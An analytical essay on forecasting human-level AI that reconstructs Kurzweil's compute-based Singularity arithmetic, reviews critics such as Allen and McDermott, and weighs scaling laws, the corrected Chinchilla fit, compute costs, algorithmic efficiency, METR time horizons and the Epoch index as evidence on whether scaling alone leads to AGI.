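The date of the Singularity depends on the figure of 10^26 cps for ten billion brains. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the argument from the 2005 book. With the arithmetic filled in, it goes like this:

1. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 cps.
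2. By then the world spends $10^12 a year on computation, compared with a little over $10^11 in 2005.
3. That is a billion lots of $1,000, so one year's new computers provide 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps, about as much as all living human brains.
4. By the mid-2040s, $1,000 buys 10^26 cps, so one year's new computers provide 10^35 cps, a billion times as much as all living human brains.

Kurzweil thinks human intelligence will not have expanded enough by step 3 for him to place the Singularity there. He considers a billionfold expansion enough.

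AI Impacts can't see why the first event would leave society more or less intact and the second would transform it. Kurzweil's definition of the Singularity doesn't explain this, and *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* describes it as vaguer than the older meaning, the arrival of machine superintelligence. The billion might make sense as an upper bound, a level by which something disruptive should already have happened. Choosing a million instead would make the date almost nine years earlier, assuming growth by a factor of 2.2 a year.

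AI Impacts also objects that the argument compares yearly production with a total stock. The human figure covers every living brain, but the machine figure covers only the computers built that year. The sentence quoted in Philosophy Now's *The Singularity Is Near by Ray Kurzweil* refers to the intelligence "created in that year". AI Impacts suspects that the two quantities are fairly similar, and a short calculation supports this. If production grows 2.2 times a year and no computer wears out, the stock is 1 + 1/2.2 + 1/2.2² + … ≈ 1.8 times the latest year's output. Counting the stock would bring the date forward by less than a year. If production grew by only 49 per cent a year, the stock would be about three times the latest output, and the date would still move forward by less than three years.

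The growth between steps 1 and 4 is a bigger problem. To get from 10^17 in 2032 to 10^26 in 2045, price-performance has to multiply by almost five every year. Kurzweil's own curve rises by a factor of about 2.8 a year in the 2040s and doesn't reach 10^26 until 2049. The book gives a range for yearly production in the early 2030s, from 10^26 to 10^29 cps, and starting from the top of that range lowers the required growth to a factor of 2.9 a year. But if price-performance grows 49 per cent a year, $1,000 would not buy 10^26 cps until the 2090s. Higher spending could make up part of the difference. The 2045 date still depends much more on fast hardware growth than the 2029 date does, because it needs a further ten-billion-fold increase after the first brain.

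This arithmetic leaves out the quality of the software. Kurzweil adds that machines will be more accurate than brains and will always be able to work at peak capacity, but AI Impacts replies that having some advantages doesn't make a machine better overall.

### Where Kurzweil expected the software to come from

Kurzweil repeatedly rejected the idea that a fast enough computer would be intelligent. In the 2005 book, in a passage that AI Impacts quotes, he calls hardware capacity "necessary but not sufficient" and the software of intelligence "even more critical". In the Edge interview, he says that without the right software "you just have an extremely fast calculator".

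Kurzweil expected to get most of the software by copying the design of the brain. The 2001 essay begins with a destructive method, in which researchers freeze a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and record every neuron and connection in each slice. Meanwhile, scanners outside the head would become sharp enough to do some of this in living people. Around 2030, billions of robots the size of blood cells, which he calls nanobots, would scan the brain from inside its capillaries. He expected complete maps of all the relevant details by the third decade of the century. In the interview he allowed thirty years for a complete map plus a mathematical model of every region, and he called that estimate conservative.

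The essay distinguishes two uses of such a scan. One is to download a particular person by reproducing every detail of the brain, including memories. This requires understanding what the small parts do, but not necessarily how the whole produces thought. The other is reverse engineering, which means working out the method each region uses and writing software that uses it too. The 2029 forecast relies on reverse engineering. The engineers wouldn't have to copy each connection, because connections within a region follow highly repetitive patterns.

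Kurzweil could point to some early successes. Watts's model of hearing followed five parallel pathways in the brain and reproduced the intermediate stages of processing as well as the final result. Researchers in San Diego wired electronic neurons into a network of living neurons from spiny lobsters, and the hybrid network settled into the same kind of stable pattern as an entirely biological one. Both results show that people can model parts of a nervous system, but hearing is an unusually favourable case because researchers know the input and can test whether a model locates a sound correctly. Nobody has a comparable test for a model of the brain regions involved in planning a career or understanding a joke.

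Kurzweil expected the remaining software to be ready on time because the resolution of brain scanning doubles every year. In AI Impacts' account of his argument, the databases of scans double about as quickly, and working models follow soon after the data. AI Impacts notes that this shows only that the software will develop fast in some sense. Kurzweil doesn't work out how many years the software would take at that pace, or compare the pace with that of hardware.

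Data and understanding can also grow at different rates. Suppose that each new level of understanding takes ten times as much data as the one before. If the data double every year, researchers reach a new level every 3.3 years, so understanding grows linearly even though the data grow exponentially, as Kurzweil says. To support a date, he would have needed evidence about how fast understanding grows, but nearly all his figures are about the growth of data.

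The 2001 essay also describes another route to the software, which people tend to forget. Kurzweil wrote that engineers could train systems that combine neural networks with other methods to understand language. He expected computers to read on their own by the second decade of the century, after which people could have them read "all of the world's literature". This is a fairly good description of what happened. But he considered copying the brain the "most compelling" route and gave it far more space.

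### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The best-known attack on this part of the forecast is a 2011 *MIT Technology Review* article by Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves. Allen co-founded Microsoft and founded an institute for brain research. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lays out the argument. Human-level AI needs software, which people could get by understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. Allen thought all three were unlikely by 2045.

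Allen's objection to the scientific route is the complexity brake. The more researchers understand about the brain, the more complicated the next level turns out to be, so progress gets harder. He also argued that neuroscience advances irregularly, through discoveries nobody could have scheduled. His examples include the findings that connections between neurons can stay stronger long after use and that parts of the cortex are organised in columns. Duplicating a brain runs into the same difficulty, because even a perfect scan has to be combined with knowledge of how each part behaves. He thought the brake also applied to AI research, which he considered far from the goal and not speeding up exponentially.

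Kurzweil replied in the same magazine that the brain's design can't be as complicated as Allen believed, because it has to fit into the genome. He had already made this argument in the 2001 essay. A full description of one adult brain would take thousands of trillions of bytes, but the genome has only about a billion, most of them redundant. He estimated that the initial design takes up around 100 million bytes, and by 2011 he had lowered this to about 25 million. On this view, almost all of the brain's complexity comes from repeating a few patterns many times and then from learning.

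The genome limits how much inherited information goes into a brain, but it is a much weaker guide to how long people will need to work out the design. Researchers have had an almost complete human genome since 2003 and still can't work out from it how the brain works, because the sequence produces a brain only through the chemistry of a growing embryo. Even a short set of instructions can be very hard to reconstruct from what it produces. So Kurzweil's reply answers the claim that every circuit in the brain needs its own explanation, but it largely fails to address the brake.

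The same argument better supports looking for a different compact design and supplying the learning from data, a method neither of them was defending. If human intelligence comes from a compact design plus a great deal of learning, engineers might not need nature's design.

AI Impacts judged that Allen hadn't offered enough evidence to evaluate his claims. Even if progress is slow and the goal is distant, we can't conclude that people won't reach it by a particular date without measuring both the speed and the distance. Kurzweil's case has the same gap, despite his many graphs. Allen's pessimism about brain science has held up much better than his pessimism about AI research.

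### McDermott's doubts and Goertzel's alternative

A similar exchange had taken place a few years earlier in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*. The Yale computer scientist McDermott (2006) criticised the 2005 book in *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI*. The AI researcher Goertzel (2007) replied in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity* that the criticisms failed, although he didn't fully accept Kurzweil's forecast either. Proulx's (2007) summary of Goertzel's paper lists three objections from McDermott: Kurzweil never proves that a Singularity is coming, a brain scanned into a computer would still not explain human intelligence, and machines can't go on improving themselves without limit.

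McDermott's point about proof is correct, but it applies equally to any forecast, since nobody can prove in advance that a technology will arrive. Forecasters should give good reasons and be honest about their uncertainty. Goertzel thought Kurzweil didn't express enough uncertainty. According to Proulx, Goertzel wanted confidence intervals around the dates because people easily become overconfident, and he preferred to describe several possible futures rather than predict one, including steady incremental progress and complete dead ends.

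The objection about scanning concerns a weak point in the route from the brain to general AI, which Goertzel breaks into stages. Researchers scan brains, build working emulations from the scans, study the emulations, and use what they learn to design systems that can improve themselves. McDermott denies that the second stage leads to the third. There is some reason to think an emulation would help a good deal, because researchers could stop it at any moment, record every signal, or remove a part and run the same second again, none of which they can do with a living brain. But easy experiments don't guarantee a theory. Researchers can read every connection strength in present-day neural networks and repeat every run exactly, and they still understand only parts of how the networks work.

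People could also build human-level AI without explaining intelligence. A working brain emulation would be as intelligent as the person whose brain it copied, even if nobody understood it any better than the original. McDermott's objection is therefore stronger against the later steps, from a human-level machine to much better ones. His doubt about unlimited improvement also concerns those steps. The 2029 forecast doesn't require self-improvement beyond the human level, and the Singularity requires machines far above people but not infinitely far.

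Goertzel thought Kurzweil had described a plausible path to human-level AI but overestimated its probability. He proposed another, in which the first human-level systems are not modelled on people and learn inside online virtual worlds. Proulx describes Goertzel's example of talking parrots in Second Life, a virtual world where people met through animated characters. Each parrot would have a language-learning program and built-in motives to use words correctly, and thousands of human players would teach the parrots by talking to them. Goertzel thought this could happen before full emulation of a human brain.

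His parrots never became the main line of research, but he was right that machines could learn language from enormous numbers of people before anyone had emulated a brain. He expected them to learn it through live conversation while controlling a body, whereas the systems that succeeded learned mostly from existing text.

### How far brain mapping has got

Brain mapping has advanced much since 2005, but it is still very far from mapping a complete human brain. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections. That year a group at Harvard and Google also published a map of one cubic millimetre of human cortex. The sample contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million connections, and the images filled 1.4 million gigabytes. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of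 a mouse's visual cortex, with around 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of tens of thousands of the neurons while the mouse watched videos.

All of these teams used the destructive method that Kurzweil described in 2001. They imaged slices of brain with electron microscopes and used neural networks to trace the cells from slice to slice. Nobody has built nanobots that can scan a brain from the inside. As of the end of 2025, no team had mapped all the individual connections in any mammal's brain.

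A human brain has more than a million times the volume of the piece that Harvard and Google mapped, so the images alone would take up more than 10^21 bytes. A millionfold increase takes twenty doublings. If the largest mapped volume of human brain had doubled every year since 2024, the pace Kurzweil claimed for brain data, it would reach a whole brain around 2044. Even at that pace, the map would come about fifteen years too late to supply software for human-level AI in 2029.

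A working model of a brain also requires more than a map of its wiring. Researchers published the wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, in 1986, but no one can yet reproduce all of the worm's behaviour from it. The diagram shows which neurons connect, but it leaves out much of how strongly they influence each other and how that changes. Allen raised this difficulty about duplicating brains. The European Union's Human Brain Project, which began in 2013 and aimed, among other things, to simulate a human brain, ended in 2023 without doing so.

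Some recent work is more encouraging for Kurzweil. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the fruit fly map into a simulation that applied the same basic rule to every neuron, and used it to predict which neurons take part in tasting and feeding. Many of the predictions were correct in living flies. Wiring alone apparently explains quite a lot in some circuits, and the simulation needed far less detail than Kurzweil's figure of 10^19 assumes. But it models fairly direct links from sensation to movement in an insect, which are a long way from the parts of a human mind that a Turing test would examine.

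### Software that came from data

Brain scans have contributed very little to today's language models. A language model is a large neural network that starts with random connection strengths. In the first and longest stage of training, it predicts the next piece of a text, and a program adjusts the connections after each batch of predictions to make the right answers more likely. Later stages train it on examples of good answers, people's ratings and problems with checkable solutions. The engineers don't need to know how the brain handles grammar at any stage. Researchers borrowed the general idea of connected neurons from biology decades ago and developed most of the rest by testing what worked.

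Kurzweil acknowledges this in his 2024 book, although he doesn't present it as a correction. He writes that researchers devised the first artificial networks before they understood in detail how biological ones are organised. He says a main advantage of neural networks is that they allow people to "solve problems without understanding them". He attributes their recent surprising successes to new algorithms, large amounts of data and cheaper computing. He still relates neural networks to the brain, particularly to his later theory of the neocortex, but he no longer treats brain scanning as a necessary first step.

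In his history of the field, Kurzweil presents computing power as the main obstacle. In 1964 he visited Frank Rosenblatt at Cornell University, who showed him the Perceptron, a network with one layer of artificial neurons that could recognise printed letters. It failed when the size or the font changed. Rosenblatt told him that passing the output through further layers would fix this, but Rosenblatt hadn't tried it, and he died in 1971.

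A single layer of artificial neurons can't detect when exactly one of two inputs is on. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and fires if the sum is greater than a threshold T. It must not fire when both inputs are off, so T can't be below zero. It must fire for either input alone, so each weight must be greater than T. The sum of the two weights is then also greater than T, so the neuron fires when both inputs are on. Adding a second layer solves the problem. In the first layer, one neuron detects "at least one" and another detects "both". A third neuron, in the second layer, fires when the first does and the second doesn't.

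In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved limits of this kind in their book *Perceptrons*, and most funding for neural networks disappeared. Networks with many layers needed more computing power and training examples than anyone had. Kurzweil calculates that computing power per dollar rose by a factor of about 2.8 billion between 1969 and 2016, and he thinks this made the old idea practical. He compares it to Leonardo da Vinci's flying machines, which had to wait for lighter and stronger materials.

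One of his anecdotes shows how little the new methods depended on a theory of the brain. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an expert on AI and cognitive science at MIT, said that getting a computer to describe the content of an image would take another cycle of basic research, which he expected to last at least two decades. The following month, Google presented a system that could do it.

The Leonardo comparison leaves out much of the invention that was needed. Rosenblatt had the idea of adding layers but no efficient way to train them. Researchers popularised one in the 1980s, and the network design behind current language models dates from 2017. Cheap hardware made it possible to test such ideas at a useful size, and perhaps made some of them inevitable, but somebody still had to find them. The book also credits new algorithms, which fits this history better than the comparison does.

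Kurzweil's forecast survived when brain mapping fell behind because he had said that the software would come, and it came from another source. This makes the third premise look more robust than his critics thought. It also means that rapid progress in AI doesn't confirm his 2005 reasoning, which derived the software's arrival chiefly from yearly doublings in brain data.

It also weakens the link between the first two premises and the date. As long as engineers planned to copy the brain's methods, 10^16 cps was roughly the computing power the copy would need to run. A network that learned from text works differently and might need much more or much less computing than a brain to reach the same ability, so the brain estimates provide only a rough comparison. To forecast from hardware along this route, people have to know how a network's abilities change with the computing power used to train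 it.

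## Whether scaling alone is enough

People who say scale leads to AGI may mean that more computing power is necessary, that computing power combined with general learning methods works better than hand-coded knowledge, or that computing power applied to known methods is enough. Hardly anyone disputes the first claim, and many people who think language models will never reach AGI still want more chips. The other two claims are much more contested, and evidence for one isn't necessarily evidence for the other.

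### The Bitter Lesson and the scaling hypothesis

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist who helped found reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) argued that in 70 years of AI research, general methods that take advantage of computing power have beaten the alternatives by a large margin. He traced this to the falling price of computing. The available computing power hardly changes during a typical research project, so researchers get better results by building in what they know about the problem. A few years later, far more computing power is available, and a general method overtakes theirs. Sutton's argument therefore depends on Kurzweil's first premise.

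Sutton also argues, in a passage that *The bitter lesson of AI research* reprints, that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in "only the meta-methods" that can discover this complexity. If Sutton is right, intricate architectures in which engineers join many specialised programs tend to be outperformed, which counts against part of Kurzweil's fourth premise.

The Bitter Lesson doesn't imply that anyone has found the right general method. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutton himself argued that language models are not that method, because they imitate what people write and don't learn from the results of their own actions.

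The best-known statement of the scaling-only view is *Scaling hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen. It describes the idea that intelligence is "'just' simple neural units & learning algorithms" applied to varied experience on a large enough scale. Gwern suggests that a small network with little data memorises examples or picks up superficial patterns. If the problems are hard and varied enough, these shortcuts stop working and the network has to learn the real regularities. Training on many tasks also gives a network expectations that help it learn new ones from fewer examples. On this account, varied training produces generality without anyone having to design it.

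Gwern insists in a later note, *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, that "the curves have not bent". Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview with Patel that he still believed in what he had called in 2017 the "big blob of compute" hypothesis. But besides computing power, Amodei's list of what matters includes the quantity and quality of data and a training goal that keeps working at larger scales. Few people seem to think that more computing power would be enough if every other ingredient stayed the same.

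### The scaling law, term by term

The main quantitative evidence for the scaling hypothesis is that language models improve very regularly as they get larger. The usual formula is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. For each token (a word or part of a word), the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigned to it beforehand, and L is the average of these losses. A model that assigns every correct token a probability of one in seven has a loss of ln 7, about 1.95.

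N is the number of parameters, the adjustable connection strengths in the network, and D is the number of tokens in the training data. A/N^α is the extra loss from the network's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from limited data. Both shrink towards zero as N and D grow. E is the loss that remains, because nobody can predict the next word of a text perfectly. A, B, E, α and β are constants that researchers estimate from many training runs.

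Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models to estimate how best to divide a fixed computing budget between model size and training data. Training takes roughly 6·N·D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens of training text, so with a fixed budget a larger model has to learn from less text. They concluded that size and data should grow at the same rate, and that the large models of the time had too many parameters for their data. They tested this with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and had taken the same amount of computing to train.

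One of their three methods of estimation went wrong, though. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published graph and fitted the formula again. The original and corrected versions are:

- 2022: L = 1.6934 + 406.4/N^0.3392 + 410.7/D^0.2849
- Corrected: L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

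The table gives these for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which would take a hundred times the training compute.

| Model and fit | Floor | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla, 2022 fit | 1.6934 | 0.0852 | 0.1423 | 1.9209 |
| Chinchilla, corrected | 1.8172 | 0.0815 | 0.0752 | 1.9739 |
| Ten times larger, 2022 fit | 1.6934 | 0.0390 | 0.0738 | 1.8062 |
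| Ten times larger, corrected | 1.8172 | 0.0366 | 0.0324 | 1.8862 |

The two versions' predictions differ by less than three per cent for Chinchilla itself, but they imply different amounts of remaining improvement. For the larger model, the 2022 fit predicts a loss that no amount of scaling could reach under the corrected formula, because it is below that formula's floor. The floor has a standard error of 0.03, so the data don't rule out a loss that low, but they also don't determine the limit very precisely.

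The fitting program was mistakenly set to average the errors over the data points instead of adding them up, which made the remaining improvements look so small that the program stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues noticed that the published uncertainty interval was implausibly narrow, since it would have taken about 600,000 training runs to produce. The faulty constants also implied an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla had used 20. The corrected constants imply about 20, so the main conclusion still holds.

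Companies no longer follow that advice very closely. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists a version of LLaMA-3 with eight billion parameters, which Meta trained on about 1,875 tokens per parameter. This wastes training compute but produces a small model that is cheap to run, which matters to a company with millions of users.

Extrapolating the formula has the same difficulty as extrapolating Kurzweil's curve. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a modified one. On one collection of training runs, both fit almost perfectly, explaining 99.5 and 99.8 per cent of the variation, but for models larger than those in the fit, the Chinchilla formula's error was three times as big as the modified formula's. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) deals with the related problem that quite different statistical models can fit the same data about equally well, which statisticians call the Rashomon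 effect.

### From predicting text to doing things

If size and data grow in the best proportion, the corrected formula makes the loss above the floor inversely proportional to the 0.178th power of training compute, so halving that part of the loss takes about 50 times as much compute. *Over eight months of progress in two* quotes a speculative estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that training Anthropic's Claude Mythos took around 10^27 operations. That would be about 1,700 times as much compute as Chinchilla's, and in the corrected formula it lowers the loss from 1.97 to 1.86, or by six per cent.

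Chinchilla could continue a paragraph fairly well, while Mythos, released in early 2026, can complete programming jobs that take an expert a day or two. Nobody could have predicted that improvement from a six per cent fall in loss, because the formula predicts an average over all kinds of text, and most tokens have little to do with difficult abilities. Suppose one token in 10,000 depends on some kind of reasoning, and the probability a model gives to those tokens rises from one per cent to nearly 100 per cent. Gaining that ability lowers the average loss by ln(100)/10,000, or about 0.0005, which is some 60 times smaller than the standard error of the floor.

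Long tasks widen the gap further. A model that gets each step right with a probability of 0.99 completes 100 steps without a mistake about 37 per cent of the time, but at 0.999 it does so about 90 per cent of the time. A small improvement in prediction can therefore turn a task the model usually fails into one it usually completes, but the scaling law doesn't predict which tasks will change in this way or when.

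*larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay from the time of GPT-3, accepted that the loss would probably keep falling but doubted that AGI would follow. It predicted that larger models would not be "smart" in any way that GPT-3 was not, and that little would come of their abstract reasoning. That prediction failed badly, but developers did more in the meantime than scale up text prediction. They also trained models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers and let them write out long chains of reasoning before replying. The essay was still right that the scaling law doesn't support the step from lower loss to AGI.

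### An exponential that somebody has to pay for

Kurzweil extrapolated how much computing power $1,000 would buy. Today's language models rely on exponential growth in total training compute, which has been much faster. Epoch AI estimates that training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and *METR Time Horizons* cites a historical rate of three to four times a year.

Computing power per dollar rises by 49 per cent a year, which accounts for a factor of 1.5 in the fivefold growth. The other factor of 3.4 comes from buying more chips and running them for longer. On a logarithmic scale, bigger budgets account for about three quarters of the growth and better hardware for a quarter.

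Kurzweil's exponential could in principle continue as long as engineers kept improving chips, but growth through spending has to stop much sooner. If the largest training run costs $1 billion in 2026 and costs keep multiplying by 3.4 a year, it will cost about $430 billion in 2031 and $1.4 trillion in 2032. *METR Time Horizons* similarly projects that continuing to scale after 2030 would cost trillions of dollars. Electricity is also a limit. Epoch AI has estimated that the power needed for the largest training runs roughly doubles every year. Five more years at that rate would take a run from 100 megawatts to over three gigawatts, the output of about three large nuclear reactors.

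Once budgets stop growing, better hardware still increases training compute by about 50% a year. But a tenfold increase then takes nearly six years instead of 17 months, and the fiftyfold increase that halves the loss above the floor takes almost ten years instead of two and a half. Even the recent pace may include jumps that nobody can repeat for long. Todd writes in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration* that Mythos might owe its results to an unusually large increase in training compute that Anthropic can't sustain.

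### How much comes from better methods

Researchers also find ways to reach the same performance with less computing, through better network designs, better training data and better ways of adjusting the connections. A 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, which makes methods nearly three times as efficient each year. Aaron Scher suggested a much higher rate in late 2025, perhaps about 60 times a year. The estimates differ partly because Scher measured how quickly later models catch up with an earlier leader, which can be easier than advancing the lead.

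The NanoGPT speedrun, a contest with a fixed goal, gives a value in between. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes how volunteers compete to train a small language model to a set standard on the same hardware. Since May 2024 they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, a 33-fold improvement. That is a factor of almost six a year over roughly two years, although tricks that help a small model may not help a very large one.

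Scaling alone does not seem to explain past progress, even at the low end of this range. If compute grew fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, better methods provided about 40 per cent of the combined growth on a logarithmic scale. If efficiency grew 60-fold a year, they provided over 70 per cent.

A defender of the scaling hypothesis can reply that better methods only bring forward what more computing would have achieved anyway. The strength of this reply depends on how fast methods improve. If they become three times as efficient each year, matching a 2026 model with the methods of 2020 would take about 730 times its training compute, which is far too expensive today but imaginable within a few decades. If they become 60 times as efficient each year, it would take nearly 50 billion times the model's training compute, and the claim that known methods are enough, though true in a sense,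 wouldn't help anyone make a forecast.

Evidence from inside Anthropic makes research look even more important. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress with Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute. It attributed roughly 80 per cent of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers this share very uncertain.

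If the old pace was 1 and the new one is 1.9, 80 per cent of the difference is about 0.7. So on METR's estimate, the use of AI contributes over a third of Anthropic's present rate of progress. This is the feedback in Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, operating more through research than through the price of hardware. Training compute grew throughout, so none of this suggests that progress would continue without that growth.

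There are good reasons to treat the result cautiously. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and outsiders can't check how METR weighed it. The earlier pace may also have been unusually slow, which would make the new pace look faster by comparison. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reports an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. The blogger Zvi concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at publicly released models could see a single jump at Mythos and no other change of pace. The case for a continuing acceleration depends on unreleased models.

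Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of computing power for experiments would prevent any such gain, though he thinks a shortage could become important later. Some methods may also work only at very large scale, or researchers may discover them only there. If so, the split between "better methods" and "more compute" is partly artificial, and better methods would become rarer when budgets stopped growing.

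### Time horizons

Many people who extrapolate AI progress now start from models' abilities. METR's chart of "time horizons" is so prominent that The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom* compares it to Moore's law. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task in a large set, mostly in software, and gives the same tasks to an AI model. METR then fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the length of the task, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. The 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50 per cent chance of success. A two-hour horizon refers to the human expert's time, and the model may need only minutes.

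Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, had a horizon of about 30 seconds. The horizon rose to four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes with OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, in December 2024, and 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) notes that in the original data, the horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. More recent estimates are closer to four months. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks, a new model had reached half that.

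In 2026 METR's tasks became too easy to measure leading models precisely. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to locate its limit, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. For Mythos, METR could establish only that the horizon was at least 16 hours. METR also had few human timings for long tasks. It had measured how long people took on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest.

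In November 2026, METR replaced the test with one with longer, more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities continue to improve exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI tests, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning works best when a program can check the answer, which could explain why coding and mathematics have improved fastest. This result is discouraging for anyone hoping that skills gained in one area will carry over to others, though it comes from only a few tasks.

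A time horizon also depends heavily on the success rate required. In METR's original measurement, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. A logistic curve through these two points, the type METR uses, gives a horizon of about two minutes at 95 per cent. This is an extrapolation from noisy data, but it shows why the 50 per cent figure is a poor guide to which jobs a company could hand over unsupervised. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of deep learning, makes the same complaint, and adds in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that much of the recent improvement probably comes from tools such as code interpreters, not from larger models.

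The tasks are unusually tidy. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists limitations that METR has acknowledged: a program scores every task automatically, no other agents cooperate or compete, and mistakes seldom have serious consequences. Naam compares the chart with figures that OpenAI and Google have released about their own staff's use of AI. By his calculation, models doing real research work succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Horizons projected from benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Part of the gap arises because METR's human testers often didn't know the project, and someone who did might work up to ten times faster. That still leaves a factor of three or four. If this factor stayed constant, it would delay any given ability by less than a year, since a factor of four is two doublings. Naam argues that the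 gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem for forecasts based on the chart.

The chart also omits cost. In a separate experiment with the NanoGPT speedrun, METR estimated that people spend about $2,500 of labour on each 1 per cent improvement. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 per run. The best two gained about 1 and 1.5 per cent, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

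### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index combines results from many benchmarks, so it covers more than software. Epoch assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty, d, and a steepness, s. A model's expected score on a benchmark is a logistic function of s·(C − d), so the score is one half when ability equals difficulty. Epoch fits all these numbers together, so it can compare models that were never run on the same benchmarks, as long as results from other models link those benchmarks. Only differences in C matter, so Epoch fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

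In September 2026 Epoch estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year over the previous two years. Naam reports a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of METR's 80 per cent horizon. At that rate the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's recent trend.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* examined four measures of progress. For three, the best fit had separate trends for reasoning models and older models, with the reasoning trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves fit those three almost as well, so Epoch couldn't determine the rate. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. Epoch also couldn't isolate the cause, because within a few months developers had increased reinforcement learning, begun training models to reason at length, and let them use more computing power for each answer.

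A straight line on the index can't be used to predict when AGI will arrive, because no score corresponds to general intelligence. A single score also doesn't show where a model is strong or weak. A model could gain ten points by becoming excellent at mathematics while remaining poor at something no benchmark tests, and that difference is essential to a dispute about narrow and general intelligence.

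### What researchers think, and why

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) is a scientific society for AI researchers. A panel of 24 researchers, led by the society's president, surveyed 475 people for its report, AAAI (2025). The panel asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to succeed in producing AGI. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 76 per cent answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

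The survey question covers all current approaches, not just language models, so the respondents were more sceptical than people sometimes suggest. The sample is less impressive, because about 67 per cent of the respondents were academics and only 19 per cent worked for companies. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* dates the panel's work to between summer 2024 and spring 2025. Most of the progress on METR's chart came later. It is also unclear whether reasoning models, which were just appearing, count as a "current approach" or as one of the new ideas the respondents thought necessary. The survey shows that most academic researchers rejected the scaling-only view in early 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether they were right.

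Ilya Sutskever's doubts carry particular weight because he helped start the era of scaling. He co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist when it built GPT-3. In a talk in December 2024, he said that training on ever more text would come to an end, since there is only one internet. A year later he told Patel that the field was returning to an "age of research", and that models generalise dramatically worse than people do. He didn't expect a hundredfold increase in scale to change that by itself.

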